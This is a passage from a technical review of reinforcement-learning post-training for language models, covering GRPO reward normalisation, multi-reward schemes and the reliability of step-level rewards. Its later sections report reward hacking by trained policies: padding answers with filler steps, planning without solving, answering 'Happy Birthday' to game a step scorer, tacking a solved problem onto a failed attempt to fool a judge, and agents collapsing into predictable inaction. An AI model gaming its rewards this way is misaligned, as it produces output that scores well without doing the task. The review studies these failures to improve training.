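In groups of eight attempts, dividing by the spread favours a task the model solves 1% of the time over one it solves 50% of the time by a factor of 1.4, compared with 5 under the arcsine formula. Larger groups produce a signal on hard tasks more often, but they also bring the weights closer to that formula. Bay and Yearick calculate that a 5% task needs 69 attempts to come within 5% of its large-group update, while a 50% task needs 11.

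They also applied the large-group weights to recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems. Dividing by the spread raised the share of the gradient coming from the easiest and hardest problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation of 6,000 tasks, GRPO improved on the hardest tasks while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The simulation used a simple formula for each task's success probability and involved no language model.

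### The division as a step size

Ge and colleagues defend dividing rewards by their spread as a way to choose how far to move the weights on each task. When a task's success rate is near 0% or 100%, its slope with respect to the weights changes slowly, so a large step is safe. Near 50%, the slope can change quickly and a large step may overshoot.

For a simplified policy, the curvature of a task's success rate $p$ (how fast its slope changes) is provably at most proportional to $p(1-p)$ at the current weights. An update moves the weights, so the bound must also hold nearby. Within a small region around the current weights, the curvature is provably at most proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the standard deviation of a pass/fail reward. A standard rule in optimisation makes the step size inversely proportional to the curvature, which under this second bound means dividing by the standard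 deviation.

They then compare how quickly each method is guaranteed to approach a point where the gradient is zero. The bound for GRPO is $C$ times the bound for the undivided method, where $C$ is 2.5 times the average standard deviation over tasks and training steps. GRPO has the better guarantee when that average is below 0.4, the standard deviation of a task with a success rate of 20% or 80%. If every task stayed at a 50% success rate, $C$ would be 1.25 and the undivided method would have the better guarantee. In runs on GSM8K, $C$ ended at 0.28 on the easier problems and 0.45 on the harder ones. These are worst-case bounds, so a smaller $C$ doesn't ensure faster training.

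The proof also assumes that the gradients of different tasks are perpendicular, so improving one task never affects another. Under that assumption the critics' objection does not apply, because any set of positive weights leads to the same best policy. The division then affects only the speed of training, but if tasks compete, it can also change the final policy. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gradients were nearly perpendicular at first and interfered more as training went on.

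Ge and colleagues propose IS-GRPO, a variant that avoids the conflict. It picks each task with a probability proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, then divides by that standard deviation as usual. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update points towards higher average accuracy. Nearly solved and nearly hopeless tasks still get larger steps, but the algorithm picks them less often.

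They compared the methods on two sizes of Qwen mathematics model, with groups of eight and three runs each.

| Divide by | GSM8K hard problems, 1.5B | MATH level 2, 1.5B | MATH training problems, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's standard deviation | 87.1% | 58.3% | 85.9% |
| Batch's standard deviation | 85.3% | 55.7% | 85.4% |
| Nothing | 84.2% | 54.1% | 86.1% |
| IS-GRPO | not tested | not tested | 87.1% |

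All the 1.5-billion-parameter runs used the learning rate that suited the undivided method best, so the comparison didn't favour division. The advantage of dividing appeared only after about 100 updates, once success rates had spread out. The larger model solved 68% of its training problems at the start. The problems it hadn't solved were similar in difficulty, and the first three methods finished within about one standard deviation of each other. In a separate experiment on harder problems, dividing by the group's standard deviation scored about six points higher than not dividing on AMC, another mathematics competition, but each method was run only once.

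Ge and colleagues point out that pass/fail groups of eight can't fully test the theory, because the multipliers of any two usable groups differ by at most a factor of 1.5. This small difference also limits how much harm critics can attribute to the division in such runs.

### When the division changes the answer

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation causes a more serious problem when outcomes are random. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bereket and Leskovec, which found that skipping this division can make a model's stated probabilities more accurate, though it slows optimisation.

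Dividing rewards by their spread can distort forecasts. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, half the attempts in a group forecast 69% and half forecast 71%, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The 71% forecasts score 0.029 more than the 69% forecasts if the event happens and 0.067 less if it doesn't. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, both differences come to 0.020, so without the division their effects on training cancel and the forecasts stay near 70%.

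Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns the two differences into +1 and −1. The policy then gets pushes of equal size, upwards 70% of the time and downwards 30% of the time, so its forecasts drift towards certainty. More samples would make the drift steadier but wouldn't correct it.

### When rewards barely vary

Graded rewards raise another concern, because two attempts may differ by an amount that means nothing. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, study agents whose reasoning stays varied on any one task but becomes much the same across different tasks. They attribute this partly to tasks where every attempt earns nearly the same reward. For advantages with only the mean subtracted, they give a limit on the size of a task's update:

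$$\|g_{\text{task}}\|\le C\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

$C$ depends on the size of the log-probability gradients. When rewards barely vary, the task reward contributes little to the update, so most of it comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus (a reward for varied output), which don't depend on whether the reasoning fits the task.

Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation cancels the $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$ on the right-hand side. The update can then be large even when the rewards barely vary, so the division can magnify noise. Wang and colleagues measure substantial gradients on tasks with almost no reward variance, and report that these gradients carry hardly any useful signal.

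Their version of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, shows how large the effect could be. The agent earns 1 point for placing a box and 10 for finishing, and loses 0.1 for each action. Suppose half the attempts at one puzzle succeed and score 10, while the other half fail and score −1. On another puzzle, every attempt fails, but half stop one action sooner and score −0.9 instead of −1. GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both groups, so it rewards stopping one action sooner as strongly as solving a puzzle.

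The proposed remedy ranks the tasks in each batch by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. With GRPO and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the success rate on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1%. It lowered the rate from 70.9% to 67.9% on FrozenLake, a navigation game in which the agent sometimes slips. The average over four tasks rose from 67.5% to 71.2%. In another test, the researchers trained on only a quarter of the Sokoban tasks at each step. The success rate was 21.1% with the quarter that had the most reward variance and 11.0% with the quarter that had the least.

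One result from the same experiments favours the division. Without filtering, GRPO scored 70.9% on FrozenLake and Dr. GRPO 23.2%, while their scores on the other three tasks were within a point of each other. Rewards in FrozenLake are either 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is never above 0.5. Dropping the division at least halves the advantages but leaves the entropy bonus unchanged, so the bonus may have dominated. This is weak evidence, because Dr. GRPO also changes how response length affects the update, and the paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between runs.

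### Dividing by the batch's spread

REINFORCE++, another method without a critic, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In the version that subtracts the group mean, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{group}}(R)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(R)}$$

Dividing rewards by their spread across the whole batch gives every task the same multiplier, which leaves the tasks' relative weights unchanged. The size of the updates still adjusts during training, because the multiplier rises when rewards vary less.

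If the two Sokoban groups make up one batch, the batch's standard deviation is 4.75. The attempts at the first puzzle get advantages of about +1.16 and −1.16, and those at the second get about +0.01 and −0.01. In the forecasting example, the small gains and larger losses also keep their correct proportions, as long as the batch contains enough other events that one outcome hardly affects the standard deviation.

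Dividing rewards by a standard deviation shared across the batch makes tasks with different reward scales affect each other. If a batch mixes puzzles whose scores vary by several points with mathematics problems scored 0 or 1, the puzzles increase the shared standard deviation, which shrinks the updates for the mathematics problems. To prevent this, the developer would have to put the rewards on a common scale first.

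In the experiments by Ge and colleagues, dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked slightly better than not dividing for the smaller model and slightly worse for the larger one. Those experiments used pass/fail rewards, so they didn't test the cases where batch normalisation should help most.

### Several rewards at once

A developer who wants correct answers in a fixed format usually adds a correctness reward to a format reward and then normalises the sum. The table shows four attempts, each scored 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. The last two columns show their advantages under two orders of operations.

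| Attempt | Correct | Format | Add, then normalise | Normalise each, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Adding first gives the only correct attempt the same advantage as two wrong ones, because all three have a total of 1.

Dividing by the spread discards more information when the reward is a sum over several goals. With two attempts and two goals worth 1 each, totals of 0 and 1 give the same pair of advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the better attempt met one goal in the first case and both in the second. Subtracting only the mean would preserve this difference, giving advantages of ±0.5 in the first case and ±1 in the second.

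Adding rewards before normalising them also lets the more variable reward dominate. Suppose half the correctness scores are −3 and half are +3, while half the format scores are 0 and half are 1, independently of correctness. The standard deviation of the sum is $\sqrt{3^2+0.5^2}$, or about 3.04. Getting the answer right then raises an attempt's advantage by 1.97, while getting the format right raises it by 0.33. This difference comes from the scales of the scores, and the developer may not have intended it.

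Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, normalise each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_j=\sum_n w_n\,\frac{r_{n,j}-\mathrm{mean}(r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_n)}$$

Here $r_{n,j}$ is attempt $j$'s score on reward $n$, and $w_n$ is the weight the developer gives that reward. In the last example, meeting either goal now raises the advantage by 2 if the weights are equal. A final normalisation across the batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards.

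The researchers tested GDPO on tool calling with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 4,000 training examples. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to +3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and values matched the reference. The format reward was 1 if the output had all the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise. Over five runs of each method, GDPO reached higher correctness and format rewards than GRPO.

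A version of GRPO that didn't divide rewards by their spread did about as well as standard GRPO on correctness, but its format reward failed to converge. One likely reason is that correctness differences can be several times larger than format differences. When every attempt in a group has the same correctness score, only format differences remain, and GRPO's division scales them up to the same spread as the rewards in other groups. Without the division, they stay small compared with the correctness differences in other groups.

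On mathematics problems with a length limit, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 updates, while GDPO's kept rising. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO's accuracy on AIME was up to 6.3% higher than GRPO's. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of normalising each reward separately, because GDPO also adds the batch step, and some runs without that step failed to converge. Normalising signals separately also worked better in the iStar experiments, which offers some independent support.

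GDPO doesn't always separate attempts with equal totals. Liu and colleagues say it would separate three attempts that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. But with equal weights, the two normalised scores for each attempt are opposites and add up to zero.

Normalising each reward also reintroduces weighting by difficulty, this time between goals. If one attempt in eight is correct and four in eight are well formatted, the correct attempt gets +2.65 for correctness and each well-formatted one gets +1 for format. A developer's weights therefore apply to rewards measured in standard deviations, not to the original scores. Liu and colleagues find that weights often fail to set priorities when one goal is much easier, because the model still optimises for the easier one. They get better results by giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold.

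### Rewards that depend on the group

Some rewards compare attempts with each other, such as a bonus for the shortest correct answer or for an answer that differs from the rest. The proof that a baseline leaves the gradient unbiased does not apply to these rewards, because an attempt's tokens affect the other attempts' scores, which are part of its baseline.

Suppose each attempt in a group of $G$ earns a variety reward equal to the share of the other attempts whose answers differ from its own. In a group of two, both attempts always get the same score, so subtracting the mean removes the reward completely and the policy gets no push towards variety. In general, subtracting the mean multiplies the average update from this reward by $1-2/G$, compared with $1-1/G$ for an ordinary reward such as correctness. In a group of eight, these factors are 0.75 and 0.875, so the variety reward loses about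 a seventh of its intended weight relative to correctness. In a group of 32, it loses about 3%.

Dividing by the standard deviation can distort such a reward far more. If all eight attempts are correct and the shortest gets a bonus of 0.01, its advantage is +2.65, the same as for a lone correct answer among seven failures. A bonus of 0.5 would give the same result, because the division cancels the bonus's size when nothing else varies. Batch normalisation would keep the bonus's effect small as long as correctness varied elsewhere in the batch.

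### Choosing a scale

Dividing by the group's standard deviation is a reasonable default when there is one pass/fail reward and groups are small. It then has little effect on the balance between tasks. In the best controlled comparison, it raised scores by two to four points over no division with a small model, but did not raise them with a larger one. The case for an alternative is stronger with larger groups, particularly if improving on some tasks makes the model worse at others. IS-GRPO is promising in that situation, but its lead at 7 billion parameters was only about a point.

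For graded or noisy rewards, dividing by the batch's standard deviation is safer than dividing by the group's, provided all the tasks use a similar scale. The same is true for forecasts of random events, where dividing by the group's standard deviation pushes the policy towards the wrong answer. This advice is based more on mathematics than on experiments, because the direct comparisons used pass/fail rewards. When there are several rewards, the evidence favours normalising each one separately and then normalising across the batch.

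The case against dividing by each attempt's length is stronger, because doing so weakens the penalty on long failures whatever the reward, and CANOPY also did worse with it.

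## Whether step rewards survive being optimised

Normalisation sets how strongly a reward changes the policy, but the direction of that change depends on the reward itself. When the reward comes from a step scorer, the policy can learn to write more of whatever the scorer overrates.

### Paid by the step

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and a PRM added a score between 0 and 1 for each step. After one pass through the training data, accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2%, whereas training with the final-answer reward alone raised it to 30.6%.

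The policy had learned to write more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and went on to steps containing a single word or an emoji. The scorer correctly gave some of these later steps low scores, from 0.12 to 0.20, but they still added to the total because no score was negative. The whole answer scored about 146 points.

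A more accurate scorer alone wouldn't have solved this problem, because when the return is a sum of positive scores, every extra step raises it.

### Clipping and differencing

Gao and colleagues propose two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $r_k$ and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}}=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0)$$

Good steps then earn nothing and poor ones lose points, so padding can't raise the total. The other remedy, which they call Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's own. In a solution of $K$ steps, step $K-1$ keeps its full score and the last step gets none, because the final answer already has its own reward:

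$$r_k^{\text{delta}}=r_k-r_{k+1}\ \ (k<K-1),\qquad r_{K-1}^{\text{delta}}=r_{K-1},\qquad r_K^{\text{delta}}=0$$

An invented four-step solution shows how they work, with $\eta=0.7$ and the reward for the final answer left out.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Return with raw scores | 3.05 | 2.10 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Reward after clipping | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
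| Return after clipping | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Reward after differencing | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Return after differencing | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Return after clipping, then differencing | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |

Subtracting the next step's score from each step's score makes the later scores cancel when the rewards are summed, so each step's return is its own score. This differs from a progress reward, which compares a step with the one before it.

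The total for the whole attempt is the first step's score, however many steps follow. Some incentive to pad remains, because each step's update depends on the return from that step onwards. A filler step scored 0.95 has a return of 0.95, while finishing has a step return of 0. Clipping the scores first removes this advantage, since the filler step then also gets 0.

| Reward used in training | MATH accuracy |
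|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Plus an outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Plus raw step scores (after one pass) | 11.2% |
| Plus normalised step scores (after five passes) | 12.4% |
| Plus clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Plus differenced step scores | 30.7% |
| Plus step scores clipped, then differenced | 31.4% |

The remedies prevented the damage, but the repaired scores then did little to improve accuracy. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using both remedies changed accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with rewarding correct answers alone, when the models always chose the most likely token. When the models sampled their answers instead, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points.

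### The lowest score instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum itself. Their method, PURE, trains on the lowest step score instead, which is how people often use a PRM to choose among finished answers. If $w$ is the lowest-scoring step, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n), & t\le w\\ 0, & t>w\end{cases}$$

Steps before the worst one share its score because they led to it. Steps after it get zero because they can't change the minimum.

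The table shows both returns for a failed attempt from the training runs, in which the model planned for three steps and then worked on the solution for six. This scorer can give negative scores.

| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Minimum-form return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
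| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Before any baseline is subtracted, the sum makes the planning steps more likely and every solution step less likely, including the two that scored well. Planning steps rarely contain anything a scorer can mark wrong, so a policy trained on the sum learned to plan without solving. In one example, it answered a trigonometry question with seven steps under headings, explaining which identities to apply but never substituting any numbers.

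With the minimum step score as the reward, training on the failed attempt also makes its planning steps less likely, as a reward for the final answer would. Adding ten more planning steps scored 0.99 would leave the minimum at −0.70.

In practice PURE uses a smoothed minimum, which needs no change to the rest of the training code. It multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

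$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

The new scores are then summed as usual. At the paper's setting of $T=0.1$, the first five steps in the table would get returns of about −0.66, the next two about −0.58, and the last two almost zero.

### What PURE achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained a scorer on OpenAI's human step labels and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. One set of runs used only step scores and another used only checked answers. A third used step scores on every problem and added checked answers for a tenth of them. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

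| Model | Before | Step scores only | Checked answers only | Step scores and 10% checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the sum of step scores collapsed at update 25, even when the reward also included checked answers. By update 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, well below that of the untrained model. Runs that used the minimum instead stayed stable for more than 200 updates. Those with step scores matched the MATH accuracy of training on checked answers alone in about 30% as many updates.

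The comparison between the sum and the minimum is convincing, but the mixed run's advantage over checked answers alone is less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the five-point lead comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The mixed run scored 82.5% on it, and the other two runs scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixed run averaged 46.0% and the run with checked answers alone averaged 45.3%. The scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, so they leave out any later decline.

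Every run trained on step scores alone eventually failed. The main run failed at update 270, when the share of correct answers fell sharply while the step reward kept rising. The policy had started to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing.

### Rewards for saying little

Cheng and colleagues explain that the scorer processes text from left to right, so its score for "Thank you" can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. Using the minimum step score also favours answers with very few steps, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

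Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found a similar pattern with two published scorers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2024 using only step scores. Rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. One scorer, from the Skywork family, encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning. With the other, from Qwen, each answer's reward was its lowest step score, and the policy learned to avoid mistakes by writing very little and not engaging with the problem. The results show that a policy can earn near-perfect step rewards while getting almost no answers right. They don't show that training destroyed an existing ability, because a model this small would probably solve few AIME problems anyway.

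Averaging the step scores lets a policy raise its reward by adding easy steps. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their average is 0.70, and adding seven easy steps that each score 0.95 raises it to 0.875. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When 40% of the reward came from the average step score and 60% from a verdict on the whole answer, the number of steps grew steadily along with the reward. When the reward used only the verdict, the policy learned to follow a failed attempt with a different problem that was already solved, and the judging model gave it full marks.

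*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it partly for how closely its criticisms matched human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical criticisms, which raised this part of the reward while its outcome reward fell.

Step rewards can also fail without being exploited. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that rule-based checks, language-model judges and scores based on the policy's uncertainty gave no useful learning signal at any of three model sizes.

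### A reward for predicting what happens next

A learned scorer can misjudge a step, so a natural alternative is to reward something a program can check. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tests one such reward in a study of 74 training runs. Wang, an independent researcher, filed predictions for most of the experiments under a cryptographic hash before the runs finished, so that nobody could alter them afterwards.

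The main experiments use ALFWorld, the text simulator of household tasks. On each turn, the agent predicts features of what it will observe next, such as its location and whether objects will be visible. A program compares the prediction with the real observation and gives an accuracy $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The turn's reward is the change in accuracy, multiplied by a small coefficient $\lambda$:

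$$r_t=\lambda\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}),\qquad \lambda=0.1$$

This looked safe because no learned judge was involved and the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel over an attempt, leaving a total of $\lambda(\Phi_T-\Phi_0)$. That total can't exceed 0.1, while completing the task earns 10. But the guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't apply here, despite the similar formula, because $\Phi$ depends on the policy's own predictions and isn't zero at the end.

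### How the coefficient cancels

In an all-fail group, every attempt has the same task reward $C$. If $s_i$ is the total change in prediction accuracy over attempt $i$, its reward is $R_i=C+\lambda s_i$. The group mean is $C+\lambda\bar s$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda\sigma_s$, so GRPO's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

Normalisation cancels the coefficient $\lambda$ when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose all four attempts fail, and only one of them improves its predictions, by the full amount. Its reward is 0.1 with $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.001 with $\lambda=0.001$, but its advantage is +1.73 in both cases, the same as for a single success among three failures.

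If one of the other attempts had succeeded and earned 10, the standard deviation would be about 4.3. The 0.1 bonus would then change the advantage by only 0.023, compared with 2.31 in the all-fail group. The prediction reward therefore alone determines the advantages when every attempt fails, but has a negligible effect when only some fail.

The cancellation is exact only if nothing else varies. Wang's agents also lost 0.1 for each invalid action, a penalty as large as the maximum prediction bonus, and the logs don't show how much the penalty and the bonus each contributed to the spread. But the baseline runs had the same penalty and never collapsed, which suggests that the prediction reward caused the collapse.

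The software also magnified the effect by treating each turn as a separate sample. It normalised up to 200 turn rewards together instead of four attempt totals, so the individual changes never cancelled out. With 200 values, a single outlier can have an advantage of up to about 14, and Wang measured both positive and negative advantages of 5 to 9 in size.

### The collapse

On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate in validation games reached 34% by update 25, began to fall at about update 45 and hit zero at update 85. By then, prediction accuracy had reached 100%, and every episode ran to the 50-turn limit. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters also collapsed.

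The agents had learned to keep their surroundings predictable. In a replay, the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It also made fewer invalid actions than the healthy model, so it would have scored higher on a formatting check. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

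As the agent explores less, more groups fail completely, which gives the prediction reward more influence and reduces exploration further. Eventually every group failed. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse, and neither did using groups of 8 or 16.

Removing the division by the standard deviation did. The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model in a final test of 140 games.

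| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward (average of three runs) | 44.1% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 0.7% |
| The same, with all-fail groups dropped | 40.7% |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward and no division | 57.9% |

The last two rows suggest that the prediction reward didn't help even when it did no harm. Removing the division after a collapse didn't help either, because by then every attempt failed and the task reward gave the policy nothing to learn from.

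Results from other algorithms fit the same explanation. GiGPO, which also divides by the group's spread, collapsed too. PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++, which don't, did not collapse with the same prediction reward. A GDPO-style version, which normalised the prediction reward separately and capped its effect, didn't collapse either but reached only 27.9% and 32.1% in two runs. Separate normalisation is therefore a poor choice for a signal whose variation means little, although it worked well for correctness and format.

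### The placebo test

Wang also tried using the predictions without rewarding them. An added supervised loss trained the model to write the correct prediction, while GRPO trained it on the task reward as usual. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate averaged 59.5% over three runs, about 15 points above the baseline.

Training the agent to predict its environment improved its task performance, but Wang concludes that the added loss helps as a regulariser, a general constraint on training, and that the content of the imitated text plays no measurable part in the gain. The run with correct predictions scored 68.6%, while comparable runs scored 81.4% with predictions shuffled between turns and 87.1% with strings of unrelated words in the same format. Repeating the ordinary updates without any text to imitate gave 48.6%, close to the baseline, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the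 gain.

The benefit was unreliable elsewhere. On WebShop, two runs with correct predictions finished 3 points above and 14 points below the baseline. With an 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs with correct predictions collapsed to zero. These results show why a study of step-level training needs a control with meaningless content. They are not evidence against rewarding predictions, since the placebo runs contained no such reward.

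### How far the result reaches

The algebra holds for a model of any size, but how often training meets its conditions needs testing, and the evidence on that is narrower. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters and all came from one family. Most variants had a single run, with a quarter of the usual training budget for ALFWorld. Some of Wang's predictions also failed, including one that the largest model would collapse last.

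The collapse recurred on WebShop, where the prediction reward cut validation success from 60.4% to 1.0% on a small catalogue and from 29.2% to 0.5% on a large one. WebShop gives graded scores, so the attempts in a group rarely all get the same task reward. The collapse only required the prediction reward to vary more than the task reward. The remaining environment was a synthetic puzzle that the models could barely solve.

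The most important limit is that the potential depends on the policy. Wang's result is a warning about rewards that look like potentials but that the policy can influence. It isn't a counterexample to the shaping theorem, because a true potential-based term would have had no effect in ordinary GRPO. In a control with random rewards of the same variance, which the policy couldn't influence, validation success fell to 23.4% but never collapsed. Rewarding an agent's model of its environment doesn't always fail, since Wang cites two published systems that did so successfully.

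### Gating, progress and fresh scorers

Defenders of step rewards reply that these failures come from poor design. One proposal is to reward good steps only when the final answer is correct, so that neither "Happy Birthday" nor a plan without a solution would earn anything. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Posterior-GRPO as a method that does this for code, using tests to decide which reasoning to reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a weaker version. A correct answer gets the full reward regardless of its steps, but a wrong answer can still get its step score, minus 0.3 if the reasoning goes in circles.

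The reasoning bonus described earlier, which only correct answers could earn, is evidence for gating because it raised average scores, though it applied to whole responses instead of steps. But gating removes the step-reward signal from groups where every attempt fails, which is where step rewards are most useful. It also doesn't prevent the cancellation, which also happens when every attempt in a group is correct and only the bonus varies. The damage should be limited, because wrong answers would reappear in the group as soon as optimising the bonus hurt accuracy.

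Another proposal is progress rewards. The best evidence for them is still the gains over outcome rewards that Setlur and colleagues reported, on models with at most 9 billion parameters. Wang tested a related idea by rewarding improvements in prediction accuracy. The policy didn't collapse, but it finished at 32.1%, against a baseline of 44.1%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. This is a weak test of progress rewards, because better predictions of a room's contents don't necessarily bring the policy closer to finishing the task.

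The remaining proposal is to keep retraining the scorer on the policy's latest attempts, so that an exploit no longer scores well once the scorer has been trained on attempts where it failed. PRIME and iStar do this, and both beat outcome-only training on WebShop. Those comparisons don't separate the benefit of retraining the scorer from the benefit of having step scores at all. Cheng and colleagues recommend retraining the scorer but didn't try it.

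In one run, a policy was trained on both step rewards and final-answer rewards, with the step scores doubled. It began writing long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. A scorer retrained on those verdicts would have learned to score repetition highly.

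## Whether finer credit is worth its cost

Even when the policy can't exploit a step reward, finer credit is worthwhile only if it outperforms ordinary GRPO with the same resources. Human labels, trained scorers and extra continuations all use resources that could instead go to sampling more attempts, which also reduces the noise in uniform credit.

### What outcome data can teach

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from final results needs about as much data as learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow moderately with the number of steps. They study offline learning, in which the algorithm has a fixed collection of $n$ attempts and sees only the total reward $R_i$ of each. It looks for step rewards whose sums best match those totals:

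$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h^i,a_h^i)-R_i\Big)^2$$

It then trains a policy as if these estimates were real step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated average reward of a policy is at most proportional to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. $C$ measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes an action in a state to how often that happens in the data.

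$C$ compares single steps instead of whole attempts. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, the data come from random choices, and a new policy always picks the first action. If each step has only one possible state, the new policy takes the first action twice as often as random choice does, so $C$ is 2. But it produces its full sequence of actions about a million times as often, because random choice produces that sequence about once in $2^{20}$ attempts. Earlier analyses of outcome data often depended on the larger ratio.

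The smaller ratio is enough because different attempts pass through the same states. Errors in the estimated rewards can cancel in an attempt's total, for example if the estimates are too high in the first half and too low in the second. But if many different first halves lead to the same state and many different second halves follow it, the errors can't cancel in every combination unless they are nearly constant.

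This result weakens the case for paying people to label steps, but not the case for step-level credit, because the method infers step rewards from the outcomes. Jia and colleagues also prove that a step's advantage under any policy can serve as its reward without changing which policy is best, provided training maximises the sum of these rewards over the whole attempt. Using the chance of success after each step as the reward can lead to a worse policy. This fits Setlur and colleagues' finding that models rewarded with a strong prover's success rate learned to rephrase the question.

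### Why the theorem doesn't settle the cost of training

For a language model, the state is normally all the text so far. Two attempts that differ in one early word share no state after that word, so coverage of the last step is the same as coverage of the whole attempt. In the 20-step example, $C$ rises from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss Direct Preference Optimization applied to tokens.

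A shorter description of the state would improve coverage, but the outcome might no longer be a sum of step rewards. For example, a proof or a program often works only if every part is right. Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that learning such a task from outcomes alone can take a number of attempts proportional to $2^H$, even when the data cover every action at every step.

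A combination lock with 20 binary digits shows how much finer credit can help. A random attempt opens it about once in a million tries, and each failure rules out only one code. If the lock marked each digit right or wrong, a single attempt would reveal the whole code.

Ren and Xie also calculate how many more attempts outcome labels can require than step rewards when the outcome is the sum of those rewards. If each of $H$ steps is worth up to 1 point, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy can take on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts with outcome labels, a factor of $H$ more than with step rewards. For a 50-step task, that factor is 50. No algorithm can avoid it in the worst case, though a pretrained model on an ordinary task may do much better.

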